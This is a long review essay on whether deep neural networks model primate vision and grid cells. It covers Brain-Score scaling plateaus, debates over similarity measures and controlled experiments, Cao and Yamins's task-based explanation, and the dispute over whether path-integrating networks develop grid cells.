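C is the amount of computation spent on training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero at a rate set by the exponent, so the neural score levels off at 0.48 and the behavioural score approaches a perfect 1. Increasing C a hundredfold multiplies the neural score's remaining distance to 0.48 by 100^(−0.16), which roughly halves it. The curves give a neural score of 0.35 at C = 10⁴, 0.42 at C = 10⁶ and 0.45 at C = 10⁸. The behavioural scores at the same points are 0.19, 0.39 and 0.54.

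The architectures converged with more training. Convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, while transformers needed far more pictures to catch up. Adding pictures helped more than adding connections. But no combination got past the plateau, and Gokce and Schrimpf concluded that further scaling would not produce better models of the ventral stream.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, go further, arguing that the match has started to get worse. On Brain-Score, networks improved as models of IT until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The best networks then explained around half of the variance, but the best scores declined among more accurate networks. A second set of IT recordings showed the same pattern for hundreds of networks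 from a public library. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT only as well as a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted the match with IT among the less accurate networks, but no design choice did among the more accurate ones.

Linsley and colleagues also have evidence about why the most accurate networks predict activity in inferotemporal cortex (IT) less well than some less accurate ones. In an online game, people marked the parts of a photograph that they thought most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. As networks became more accurate, their maps grew more like the human ones, until the best match captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Beyond that point, the maps of more accurate networks were less like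 the human ones. The most accurate networks drew on backgrounds, overall statistics of the picture and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks both to name objects and to match the human maps, the networks also predicted IT better.

These results fit the correlated-features example well. A network can improve its accuracy on ImageNet by using backgrounds and watermarks to identify objects, though a monkey's neurons may respond to different features. In early networks, greater accuracy came mostly from features that brains also use, but in later networks it seems to have come from other features.

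It is less clear whether the match has fallen or only levelled off. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that different teams had trained in different ways, so the networks differed in more than accuracy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) repeated the scaling analysis with eight datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of human brain measurement, and found that the match levelled off in all of them. Networks from the public library, which the researchers had not used to fit the curves, followed the same trend. The wider evidence therefore favours a plateau on average, which still counts against the idea that better recognition automatically brings a network closer to the brain.

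In the same study, the largest gains came from using more recorded responses to fit the weights that link the network to the brain, and the score kept rising with each doubling of the data. A higher score can therefore result simply from having more recordings, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

### What a similarity measure assumes

Bojana Grujičić objects to these comparisons on philosophical grounds in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. She accepts the 3M requirement and that a mechanism can be described abstractly, by what it represents at each stage. But she disputes that representational similarity analysis shows that a network has the same representations as the brain.

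Her argument depends on which features of brain activity carry information. Correlation, unlike Euclidean distance, ignores the overall level of activity in an area. Researchers who use correlation assume that later neurons do not use that level to tell an orange from a pear, while those who use Euclidean distance assume that they may. A network could match the brain on one measure and not the other, and nobody has shown which assumption about the mechanism is right for object recognition.

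She illustrates this with a study of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned people as they looked at faces turned to five angles, from one profile to the other. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single angle, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45° to the left and right. The difference matters for theories of how we recognise a face from any side. The single-angle hypothesis explained the scans better when the researchers used correlation, but the two did equally well when they used Euclidean distance.

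Grujičić concludes that a good match does not make a network a how-actually explanation. This seems right, but experiments could fill the gap. Researchers could test whether changes in the overall level of IT activity affect what an animal reports seeing, and choose the similarity measure accordingly. Some are already moving in this direction. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, for example, criticizes the usual measures for ignoring which features a system uses to do the task.

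She also argues that such networks are not even how-possibly explanations, because their designers idealise so heavily and use so little theory that the solutions barely constrain what the brain might be doing. This is harder to accept, since a network that names objects from pixels through successive layers shows one way recognition could happen. Its differences from real neurons make it less likely to be the true account, which is why it counts as only a possible one.

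### Another brain as the standard

Researchers who want to keep using scores have tried to make them stricter. In 2025 Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a network passes if it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another, under the same method of comparison. Cao and Yamins's 3M++ also uses other animals as the standard.

Höfling and colleagues applied this test to 47 networks, using scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. The networks included 26 copies of one architecture trained on different tasks in indoor scenes, along with object recognisers, caption-matching networks and several networks trained on video. For each of 19 visual regions, the researchers used a thousand clips to choose each network's best layer, then scored that layer on 102 other clips with both linear predictivity and representational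 similarity analysis.

The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, had the highest scores overall. A caption-matching network and one trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes came close. A network counted as effectively equivalent to the winner if its average score fell within the range the winner's average could plausibly take with a different sample of viewers. In most brain regions, several very different networks met this criterion.

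With linear predictivity, the best networks matched or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every region, but the scores were low. One of the best networks explained only 17% of the variance in V1. The brain-to-brain score was also low, because a person's scan is noisy. Suppose two viewers' voxels carry exactly the same signal, with a variance of 1, and each also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The two voxels then correlate at 0.5, so each explains 25% of the other's variance. A network's prediction has no such noise. If it correlates with the true signal at 0.75, it explains 0.75² × ½, or 28%, of a voxel's variance. The network therefore scores higher than the other viewer's voxel while missing nearly half of the signal.

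A better standard is the average of the other nine viewers' scans, because averaging removes most of the noise. In the example, this average would explain 45% of the variance, well above the network's 28%. Höfling and colleagues also computed such a reference, which was substantially higher, and they suggest that it may be a more meaningful target. With representational similarity analysis, the networks fell well short of the ceiling even by the easier standard. In V1, the best network reached 57% of the brain-to-brain score.

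The researchers then added a test of how regions relate to one another. They took one region, say V1, in one viewer and measured how well it matched each of the 19 regions in another viewer. These 19 numbers are the region's alignment pattern. V1 should match the other viewer's V1 best, nearby areas fairly well and distant ones poorly. To get a network's pattern, they took the layer that best matched V1 and scored it against all 19 regions. The final score is the correlation between the two patterns.

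In a hypothetical example with only four regions, V1's pattern in the brain is 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Network A's pattern is 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and network B's is 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Both score 0.5 on V1, so an ordinary benchmark ranks them equally. But A's pattern correlates perfectly with the brain's, while B's correlation is −0.95 because its "V1" layer matches the higher areas slightly better than it matches V1. B's layer may be useful for predicting many parts of the brain, but it is a poor model of V1.

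The patterns were very similar across viewers but differed between regions. For six of the regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between areas, which other researchers had traced in scans of 1,065 people. Every network fell short of the brains on this test, and the networks with the highest ordinary scores often did not do best on it. The V-JEPA networks did poorly in most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be equivalent to the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern, few candidates remained for most regions.

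This is an improvement because it separates networks that ordinary scores cannot. But it still relies on activity alone, so a network could reproduce all the relations between regions without the connections that produce them in the brain. The evidence so far also comes from ten people and one kind of scan.

Thobani and colleagues tighten the standard in another way, by making the mapping condition of 3M++ more precise. They define the right maps, which they call the inter-animal transform class, as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. A map that is too strict misses real similarities between two animals' V4, and one that is too loose makes V4 look like IT. They therefore score each kind of map on both, using

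s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here s = (b − a)/b, where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. If a map gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, s is 0.75. A looser map might lower a to 0.1 and b to 0.3, which gives 0.67. A stricter map might raise a to 0.6 and leave b at 0.8, which gives 0.25.

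In tests on copies of one network, with layers treated as brain areas, the map that scored best first undoes the units' nonlinear function and then mixes the units linearly. A seven-layer network used as the map predicted about as well but blurred the differences between layers. So with the right map, accurate prediction need not conflict with the ability to tell mechanisms apart. This may also help explain why AlexNet predicted another AlexNet no better than it predicted the brain, since a linear map understates how alike two copies are.

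Even the right mapping between network and brain would not solve the problem of correlated features. Mapping in both directions, as Thobani and colleagues do, catches features that the network has and the brain lacks, but a correlation is the same in both directions. If a neuron responds to object size and a network unit to background blur, or the reverse, then in photographs where size and blur correlate at 0.9, each explains 81% of the variance in the other. Only testing the animal and the network on pictures in which size and blur vary independently reveals the mistake.

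## Whether vision networks see as people do

Psychologists who study vision have long used pictures in which one feature changes and the others stay the same. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that researchers should compare networks with human vision in the same way, and that networks mostly fail such tests. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from other researchers, including several who build and rank such networks.

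### The argument against rankings

People who call networks the best models of human object recognition usually point out that networks name the objects in photographs more accurately than other models do, and that they best predict people's mistakes and the activity of the visual cortex. In each case, researchers run a network on a large, varied collection of pictures and calculate an overall score, which Bowers and colleagues call a prediction-based experiment. In a controlled experiment, by contrast, a researcher changes one factor to test a hypothesis, for example by comparing how well people recognise photographs and line drawings of the same objects.

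One objection is that correlated features, such as object size and background blur, can give a network a high brain-similarity score for the wrong reason. In a simulation by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, a network learned to classify pictures by a small patch of added pixels. When the patches were in certain places, the network's representational similarity to monkey inferior temporal cortex was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

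Averaging can also hide a failure. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score took half of its behavioural score from a study with 17 ways of altering pictures, such as removing everything except the edges, and averaged the results. Each alteration therefore counted for about 3% of the behavioural score, so a network could fail completely on one of them and still score 97% if it matched people perfectly everywhere else. The ten highest-ranked networks agreed poorly with people about edge-only pictures, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 means that two observers get exactly the same pictures right and wrong, and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would produce.

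Bowers and colleagues also doubt that people's visual systems evolved to name objects. They think the visual system builds a description of what is in front of us, including the shapes and parts of things, which we use for reaching and reasoning as well as for naming. Training a network only to name objects doesn't push it to build such a description if a shortcut gives the right label.

### Four experiments

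In the best-known experiment, reported in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a computer technique to give the shape of one object the surface texture of another. People who saw a cat with an elephant's skin mostly called it a cat, but networks trained on photographs tended to call it an elephant. One network gave "elephant" a probability of 64%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

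Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this result is less clear than it looks. The borrowed surface often carried bits of the other object's outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they cut each photograph into nine squares and shuffled them, but only 28% when they used 36 squares. The network seemed to depend on small pieces of shape, which the finer cuts destroyed.

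The 20 people in the study kept 98%, 97% and 76%. The experiment shows that people can recognise objects from smaller fragments than the network can. It doesn't show that they need an object's overall shape to recognise it in a photograph, since they lost so little when the nine squares changed places.

Nicholas Baker and colleagues had already found evidence in 2018 that networks rely on local shape. They tested networks and people on altered silhouettes, which have no texture. Roughening the outline changed the small-scale edges but kept the overall shape. Rearranging the parts kept most of the small-scale edges but broke up the overall shape. Networks had more trouble with the roughened outlines, while people had more trouble with the rearranged parts.

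Another experiment tests how people and networks respond to changes in the relations between parts. In 1996 John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise simple figures made of lines, then showed them altered versions. In one version, a line had moved from above the line it touched to below it. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more of the picture but left every line above or below the same neighbours. People rarely mistook the first version for the original but often mistook the second for it. Networks that had learned the same figures mistook both for the original, even after training on relations of this kind.

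The last experiment concerns crowding. People find it much harder to judge whether the upper of two short vertical lines is to the left or right of the lower one when a square surrounds the lines. Adding a row of squares on either side makes the task easier again, presumably because we group the squares together and see the lines as separate. Standard networks do not show this improvement, called uncrowding. A model from the psychologist Stephen Grossberg's group, which has circuits designed for grouping, reproduces some of it.

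The experiments on relations and crowding are harder to dismiss than the one on texture, because their pictures are simple enough that we know exactly what changed. But lines and squares are very unlike the images the networks were trained on, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than a lack of grouping or relations.

### Whether psychology has better models

James DiCarlo and Martin Schrimpf, who helped to create Brain-Score, were among those who replied. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) say that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks without offering a better alternative. They argue that a model of vision must take images as input, as vision does. Psychologists tend to build a separate model for each illusion and test it on a few specially drawn pictures, which cover almost none of the images a person could see. DiCarlo and colleagues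 doubt that these separate models will ever add up to a model of vision.

They were also turning the experiments into Brain-Score tests. In the first, based on a later study by Baker and James Elder, some networks came as close to the human results as the noise in the data allowed. Some other experiments were harder to use. Three relied on measures such as reaction times, which networks have no standard way to predict, and two tested networks without collecting any data from people. The lack of human data is generally a fair complaint, but it matters little in one of the two cases, where the networks had to say whether two shapes were the same, because people do this easily with no training.

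In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues name several alternative models. Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model, JIM, recognises line drawings by their parts and the relations between them, and so explains why people notice when a relation changes. Grossberg's models explain a range of illusions. None of these models can name the object in a photograph, but Bowers and colleagues call that ability "a perk, not a barrier to entry". They welcome controlled experiments on Brain-Score, provided that it reports the effect of each manipulation instead of combining all the results into one ranking. They also complain that DiCarlo and colleagues never address their main objection, that networks may predict well by relying on features that are merely correlated with the ones people use.

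The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bowers and colleagues accept that networks predict responses to photographs better than anything else does. But the best available predictor can still be a poor explanation, and which model is best depends on the phenomenon. Grossberg's model better explains why extra squares make the lines easier to see. JIM cannot explain how anyone recognises a cat in a photograph, because it does not take photographs as input. DiCarlo and colleagues are right to worry that a model of crowding may not apply outside the laboratory, but that doesn't make standard networks a good account of crowding.

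### What newer networks can do

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept most of the failures on the list, including crowding, and agree that some researchers have exaggerated how closely networks resemble human vision. But they think each failure applies only to the networks of its day, and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". For example, networks once coped badly with distorted pictures, but some now match or outperform people on many kinds of distortion. They add that we need both prediction and explanation, because we cannot trust an explanation that predicts nothing.

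Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks, and that continuing to work on them was the first of the four approaches they recommended. Nor do they reject prediction, since a controlled experiment also tests predictions, but under conditions designed to rule out other reasons for success. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much we can expect from further progress. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, were less hopeful than Wichmann and colleagues. They argued that larger and more accurate networks were becoming less like us, and later made the same argument about IT recordings.

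Several of the failures have disappeared in later experiments. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern method kept 62% of its accuracy after the 36-square shuffle, compared with 28% for an older version with the same architecture. CLIP, the caption-matching network, kept 76%, the same as people. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test.

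Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested sensitivity to overall arrangement more directly. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network can tell them apart only by the arrangement. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right.

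The 86 networks' scores varied widely, and the best came close to human scores. Two transformers of the same size, both about 75% accurate on ImageNet, scored 24% and 78%. The first had learned from labelled photographs and the second from pictures with captions. Networks that learned from pictures without labels also did well. A network's accuracy at naming photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes account of the whole object.

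Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested a more demanding kind of grouping. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with scattered fragments and asked 50 people to choose from 12 categories after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The more fragments there were, the better people did, roughly according to

accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51

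where x is the percentage of the maximum number of fragments. This gives about 21% correct when x is 12 and 83% when x is 100. Guessing would give 8%. For networks that named the objects with no further training, the fitted curve rises only from 7% to 15%. For networks with a new output layer, trained on 120 fragmented pictures, it rises from 25% to 44%. These networks started level with people, but extra fragments helped them much less.

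Of the 1,038 networks in the study, those with the most training pictures did best, and the number of pictures mattered much more than the architecture. Only networks trained on about 5 billion pictures began to approach human performance. Without any extra training, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, was nearly as good as people.

### What they still get wrong

Some of the failures remain. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox of pictures that Bowers's group built from 30 psychological findings. The March 2026 version reports tests of 15 networks, including the two then highest on Brain-Score, on nine of the findings.

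Some of the results were like people's. When one shape partly hid another, the networks tended to treat the hidden shape as complete. They were also more sensitive to changes in features that stay the same from most viewpoints, such as whether an edge is straight, than to changes in features that vary with viewpoint, such as how strongly it curves. And most of them judged the lower of two identical arcs to be longer, a common human illusion.

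Most of the networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing fins at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on network to read the length of a line from the main network's activity, using pictures with the fins scrambled, and then showed it the illusion. The networks also remained insensitive to relations between parts. When only shape was available, as with objects drawn in dots, people recognised more than 90% of the pictures and the networks recognised far fewer.

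The researchers reported each network's results from the layer with the largest effect. This favored the networks, since some of their similarities with people disappeared in other layers. But the researchers describe their analysis as superficial and expect that someone could build networks that pass many of the tests. They did not test general-purpose models like GPT-4o, or run any network on the toolbox's crowding pictures, so we cannot tell from these results whether the latest systems show uncrowding.

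### Whether more training answers the objection

A network can come to prefer shape over texture by getting worse at using texture, without getting any better at using shape. To reduce texture bias, researchers can train a network on pictures whose textures have nothing to do with the objects, and the network then prefers shape when shape and texture conflict. But when Doshi and colleagues tested such networks on their anagrams, they found little or no improvement. Two other methods that increase the preference for shape, one of them training the network to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels, did not help much either.

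An experiment by Gaurav Malhotra and others in Bowers's group supports the same conclusion. People and networks learned to sort unfamiliar figures that they could tell apart either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all, while networks relied on the other features. A network that had already learned to prefer shape did not carry that preference over to the new figures. It too relied on the other features, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers.

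In cases like these, the extra training removed the example but did not answer the objection. The best networks in the anagram experiment, however, had not been trained on such pictures. Their ability came from general training and carried over to a test unlike that training, which is much better evidence that they have acquired something like the human ability. The fragment experiment gives similar evidence for GPT-4o, which had no extra training, and weaker evidence for the best of the other networks, which approached human performance only after their new output layers had learned from 120 fragmented pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found some carry-over when they trained small networks on fragments. These networks preferred shape to texture more strongly than a network trained to prefer shape, although they got slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures.

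Even so, a network may have acquired the ability in a way that people could not. We move our eyes about three times a second, so someone awake for 16 hours a day would need about 79 years to take in 5 billion views, most of them nearly the same as the one before. Yet infants recognise line drawings the first time they see them. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that human experience may differ in kind from internet photographs, for instance because everyday objects so often partly hide one another. If they are right, a network trained on more lifelike pictures should need fewer of them.

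The network may also use a different mechanism from the brain's. Neuroscientists have usually explained our ability to join up fragments by the sideways connections between neurons in V1. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that the task does not require these connections, because networks without them learned to do it when given enough data. If people do use these connections, the networks match human behaviour without sharing its mechanism, and they are at most a how-possibly explanation of the human ability, meaning an account of how it could work.

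Looking inside the networks can narrow this gap. Doshi and colleagues examined a transformer that scored 61% on the anagrams. When they let each patch of the picture draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking the nearby patches instead hardly changed the score. The network therefore recognises the arrangement by comparing distant parts of the picture about halfway through its processing. Neuroscientists could look for a similar stage in the brain, which they could not do from the score alone.

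Improving networks through training also does not answer the part of the objection about method. Researchers needed controlled experiments to discover that networks relied on local features, and further experiments to find out which newer networks no longer do, because the rankings would not have shown either.

### Networks as a research programme

Other defenders of networks think it is a mistake to judge the whole approach by individual failures. In 2023 Adrien Doerig and colleagues described using networks to model the brain as a research programme, in the sense of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to Lakatos, scientists can reasonably keep a programme's central ideas while they revise the theories built on them. The programme is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only patch up failures that critics have already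 found. Tal Golan and colleagues, including some of the same people, made a similar case in their reply to Bowers's group. They described networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, so no single failure could refute the approach. One philosophical version of this defence adds that the networks in a programme can offer different kinds of explanation, from general models of how a process could work to detailed models of how particular brain areas do work.

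Bowers and colleagues answer that they object to claims that particular networks resemble human vision, and that nobody thinks one bad network refutes all networks. This seems right. By the same reasoning, one network's success does not show that networks in general explain vision. Someone who says that a certain network is the best model of the ventral stream has to defend that claim against the experiments the network fails.

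Lakatos's standard is still useful for judging the programme as a whole, and by it the record is mixed. Bowers and colleagues say that networks rarely make surprising predictions that controlled experiments then confirm. This is too harsh about neurons, since researchers have used networks to design images that activate V4 cells more strongly than any natural picture they tried. It is closer to the truth for perception, because most of the work on texture and shape has repaired failures that psychologists found first.

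Some researchers, however, have used networks to ask why people see as they do. Jelmer de Vries and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories much as people do, while one trained to tell natural from man-made scenes did not. They suggested that learning about objects may shape our colour categories. Bowers and colleagues point out that an untrained network also showed some of the effect, which weakens the case. They have fewer doubts about a study of gloss by Katherine Storrs and colleagues, in which networks trained without labels misjudged gloss in the same way people do, but networks trained with labels did not. This suggests that we may learn to see gloss without anyone telling us which things are shiny.

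## Grid cells and explanation by the task a brain must solve

The studies of colour and gloss used networks to investigate why people see as they do. Cao and Yamins think that researchers can also use networks to explain why brain areas respond as they do. On their view, V4 responds as it does because the animal has to recognise objects, and few systems can do that in any other way. If so, we would have a reason to expect the same causes to produce the activity of a network and a brain, even when researchers have compared only the activity itself. The hardest test of the idea has come from grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of where it is. Several groups reported that networks trained to track position developed grid cells. Another group then trained more than 11,000 networks, and most of them tracked position well without developing grid cells.

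### Why a hard task might leave few solutions

In a companion to the paper that set out 3M++, Cao and Yamins argue that we understand a system when we know what its behaviour depends on, including the task that shaped it as well as its parts. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a single layer of units to transmit pictures while keeping their total activity low. The units came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as V1 neurons do. The weights follow no short formula, but we can still say why the units detect edges: doing so lets them transmit pictures with little activity. Cao and Yamins see the object-recognition networks as extending this kind of explanation to a harder task and to V4 and IT.

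Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which every point is one setting of a network's weights and the height is how well that setting does the task. If there is one peak, any successful system must be near it. If there are many scattered peaks, the one evolution found is largely an accident. Their contravariance principle says that the harder the task, the fewer and more alike its solutions. They count task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. Naming a thousand kinds of object in photographs should have far fewer solutions than telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. So they advise modellers to begin with the difficult, realistic task, although experimenters usually prefer to simplify.

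Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but only part of it is true by definition. If every solution to A also solves B, then A cannot have more solutions than B, though its solutions need not be more alike. Suppose B accepts any number whose square is between 1 and 9, and A accepts only numbers whose square is 4. A has two solutions, 2 and −2, and they are further apart than most pairs of numbers that B accepts. Researchers have to find out for each hard task whether its solutions form one cluster or several. Cao and Yamins accept this, since they describe the strength of a constraint as an empirical question.

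### Fins and miracles

Biologists explain fins in a similar way. Several lineages evolved them separately because there are few good ways to swim. Cao and Yamins compare a network's architecture to an animal's anatomy, its training objective to fitness, and its learning algorithm to evolution and learning together. Neither training nor evolution has to find the best possible solution. The advantage of networks is that researchers can repeat their training under different conditions, which is impossible with evolution.

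The comparison also shows where such explanations fail. A network that solves the task should resemble the brain if the task has only one solution, or if separate lineages keep evolving similar ones. If the task was easy and evolution found one solution out of many, the network may not resemble the brain. Descendants may all inherit that solution, which makes it look necessary. Development can also limit the available solutions for reasons unrelated to the task. The explanation also fails if the modeller's task is not the one the animal faced, or if the network's resources differ too much from the brain's.

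Cao and Yamins infer from a model's success that it shares structure with the brain. They support this inference with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific realism. Putnam thought that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ronald Giere illustrates the argument with the structure of DNA. The pattern of spots in the X-ray photographs would have been very unlikely if the real molecule had not been much like James Watson and Francis Crick's model. Cao and Yamins argue that, similarly, a network trained only on labelled photographs would be very unlikely to predict V4 neurons unless it had something important in common with the brain.

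They admit that the no-miracles argument is controversial, and they require the prediction to be difficult. For vision, their evidence of this difficulty is that the controls did worse. The argument also requires that the modeller did not try one setting after another until the known answer came out, because that would make the match unsurprising.

### Cells that fire in a lattice

A place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in one or a few particular places. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different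 amounts. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings. Nearby conjunctive cells also fire in a lattice, but only when the animal faces a certain way.

The leading account of grid cells is that they perform path integration, working out where an animal is by adding up its own movements. In one experiment, removing a receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice got worse at tasks that depend on path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of two decades of theory, explains why grid cell modules suit path integration.

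A corridor with 12 positions would need 12 place cells if each cell fired at only one position. Seven grid cells could cover the same corridor, with three in one module, each firing at every third position, and four in another, each firing at every fourth. Each position then has its own pair of active cells. At position 7, these are the cells for remainder 1 after dividing by 3 and remainder 3 after dividing by 4. One step forward to position 8 moves the activity in each module on by one cell, to remainders 2 and 0. The same rule works everywhere because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. If the cells fired at scattered places instead, the brain would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

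### Networks that developed grids

In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to compute a simulated animal's position from its velocity. Some hidden units fired at positions that formed a lattice, though the lattice was often square. The same year Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger, more complicated network and concluded that grid-like responses "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

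Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), tried to explain when this happens. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) extended that work and reported that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The group's own network had recurrently connected hidden units and had to produce the activity of a set of simulated place cells. It developed regular hexagonal grids when the hidden units could not have negative activity and each simulated place cell had a surround, a ring around its preferred place in which its activity fell below zero. When negative activity was allowed, the grids were irregular with the surround and square with broad place cells that had no surround.

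The explanation concerns the target outputs. We can describe any pattern of activity across the floor as a sum of ripples of different frequencies. A hidden layer that has to reproduce the place cells economically does best to represent the strongest ripples. The target was close to the difference of Gaussians that describes retinal ganglion cells. In one dimension, take a bell curve of width 1 and subtract another that is half as high and twice as wide. The strength of the ripple with frequency k is then

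e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

This strength is 0 when k is 0, about 0.47 when k is 1 and 0.13 when k is 2, so the strongest ripples all have about the same spacing. For the narrow bell curve alone, the strengths are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the strongest component has frequency zero, which means it is uniform and has no pattern. On a two-dimensional floor, three ripples of equal spacing that cross at 60° add up to a hexagonal lattice, and Sorscher and colleagues proved that requiring activity to be non-negative favours this combination.

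This explanation does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues point out that a feedforward network trained by Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues also develops grids, although it receives no velocity signal and does no path integration. They accept that the existence of grid cells alone does not imply path integration.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), asked how likely a network trained on path integration is to develop grid cells. Using code published by earlier groups, they trained more than 11,000 networks to track an animal in an arena 2.2 metres square. They varied settings such as the architecture, the nonlinear function, the training algorithm and the form in which the network reported position. A network passed the task if its average error was below 10 cm. It counted as having grid cells if even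 one hidden unit scored high enough for six-fold symmetry, which is a very lenient standard.

Most of the networks learned the task, but few met even this standard for grids. The researchers had also searched mostly around settings already known to work, so a wider search would probably have found grids in an even smaller share of networks.

What mattered most was the target output:

- Networks that had to report coordinates, or the activity of place cells shaped like simple bell curves, did not develop grids.

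- Grids appeared when the target had a surround of a very specific shape. The earlier papers described it as the difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a slightly different function, which amounts to one particular ratio of heights. The function in the papers gave no grids. When the researchers varied the heights around the ratio that worked, only one run out of 1,086 beat the networks trained with the original code, and two more runs that differed from it only in their random starting point failed.

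- Real place cells vary in size and often have several preferred places. When the researchers gave the target cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately, and the grids disappeared.

When grids did appear, they almost always formed a single module, whereas the brain has several. The width of the target cells set the grid spacing, so the spacing was the programmer's choice and could not count as a prediction about the brain.

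These results weaken inferences from task to structure and from structure to task. Thousands of networks integrated paths without developing grids, so the need to integrate paths does not explain why the brain has grids rather than another solution. Dordek's network developed grids without integrating paths, so finding grids in a brain does not show that path integration produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these models would almost certainly never have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. The no-miracles argument therefore does not support the models, because it assumes that the modeller did not choose the settings with the answer in mind.

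They don't conclude that task-trained networks can tell us nothing. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round red things, so we can expect to find one in a brain that does this. But a population of neurons can carry that information in many ways, so the task alone will seldom determine how single neurons respond.

### The replies

Sorscher and five colleagues, including Yamins and Aran Nayebi, who had used similar networks to predict entorhinal recordings, replied in November 2022. They understood the 2022 paper to be alleging undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that the unified theory already covered the results. They also reported that grids survived changes in the width of the target cells, and that plain bell-shaped targets could produce lattices with the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute the reply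 in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply had tested widths only from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, small changes in width could make the grids disappear, even in networks the same size as Sorscher's. The lattices from bell-shaped targets were square, and the network that produced them was more complicated, with half of its grid units switched off at random during training. When fewer units were switched off, or the learning rate was different, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position. Their main objection had always been that the papers' headline claims credited path integration when the targets had been chosen to produce grids, not that the networks needed tuning.

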